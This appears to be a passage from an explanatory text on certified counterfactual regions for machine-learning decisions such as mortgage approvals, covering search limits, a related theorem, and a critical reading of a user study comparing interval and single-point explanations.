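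Whole-number features can make a stated tolerance misleading. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) used boxes of radius 0.05 on scaled features to explain predicted house prices. One feature was the number of bathrooms, which could be 1, 2 or 3. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, these values are 0.5 apart, so a box contains at most one of them. The number of bathrooms then has to match exactly, even though the interval appears to allow some variation.

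### When the search finds nothing

The 15 mortgage applicants for whom Polaris found no stable correction may still have had one. The search can miss a region. It also changed only two mortgage features at a time, so it could not find a correction that requires three. Even if an exact search proves that no stable correction exists, the proof covers only the chosen radius and the features the search was allowed to change.

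Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that if people can change every feature and the causal equations are linear, one stably accepted input guarantees everyone a stable correction, because they can all change their features to match it.

When a search fails, a lender could try regions it has already certified for other applicants. Applicants' fixed features usually differ, so a verifier would have to recheck each region with the new applicant's values. If that fails too, the lender should say that it found no correction, not that the applicant has no way to get approved.

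### Whether people understand regions

Zhang and colleagues limited mortgage corrections to two features because they expected corrections with more features to be hard to understand, but they did not test this with users. According to a review cited by Röber and colleagues, only 7% of papers that propose counterfactual methods include any user evaluation.

Röber and colleagues compared regions with single points in an online study of 236 people, who estimated Dutch house prices with the help of an AI model. Participants received no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual point, or intervals from the method of Maragno and colleagues. Three of the study's five researchers had also helped develop that method.

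| Task | Intervals compared with no explanation | Single points compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| estimate the price after seeing the AI's prediction | smaller errors (p < 0.05) | no significant difference (p = 0.079) |
| guess what the AI will predict | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| choose between the AI's estimate and one's own | chose the AI more often (p < 0.01) | no significant difference |
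| the same choice with three of ten features hidden | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior, but they found no statistically significant differences between the types of explanation. The study supports intervals over no explanation, but does not establish whether they are better than single points. The participants were also estimating prices, not trying to change a decision about themselves.

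People in the study who saw intervals relied on the AI more, but they were no better at predicting what it would do. Everyone used the same model, so the study could not show whether the extra trust was justified. If loan applicants respond the same way, a certified region could increase their trust in a network that is usually wrong when it rejects someone.

People may also care about things the usual distance measures leave out. In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), common metrics did not match what users preferred. The researchers then interviewed 43 people to test further hypotheses, including that people prefer rounded values to very precise ones, even when the precise change is smaller. A verified region lets the lender round safely. For example, if the network accepts every x2 from 1.06 to 1.2, the lender can recommend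 1.1.
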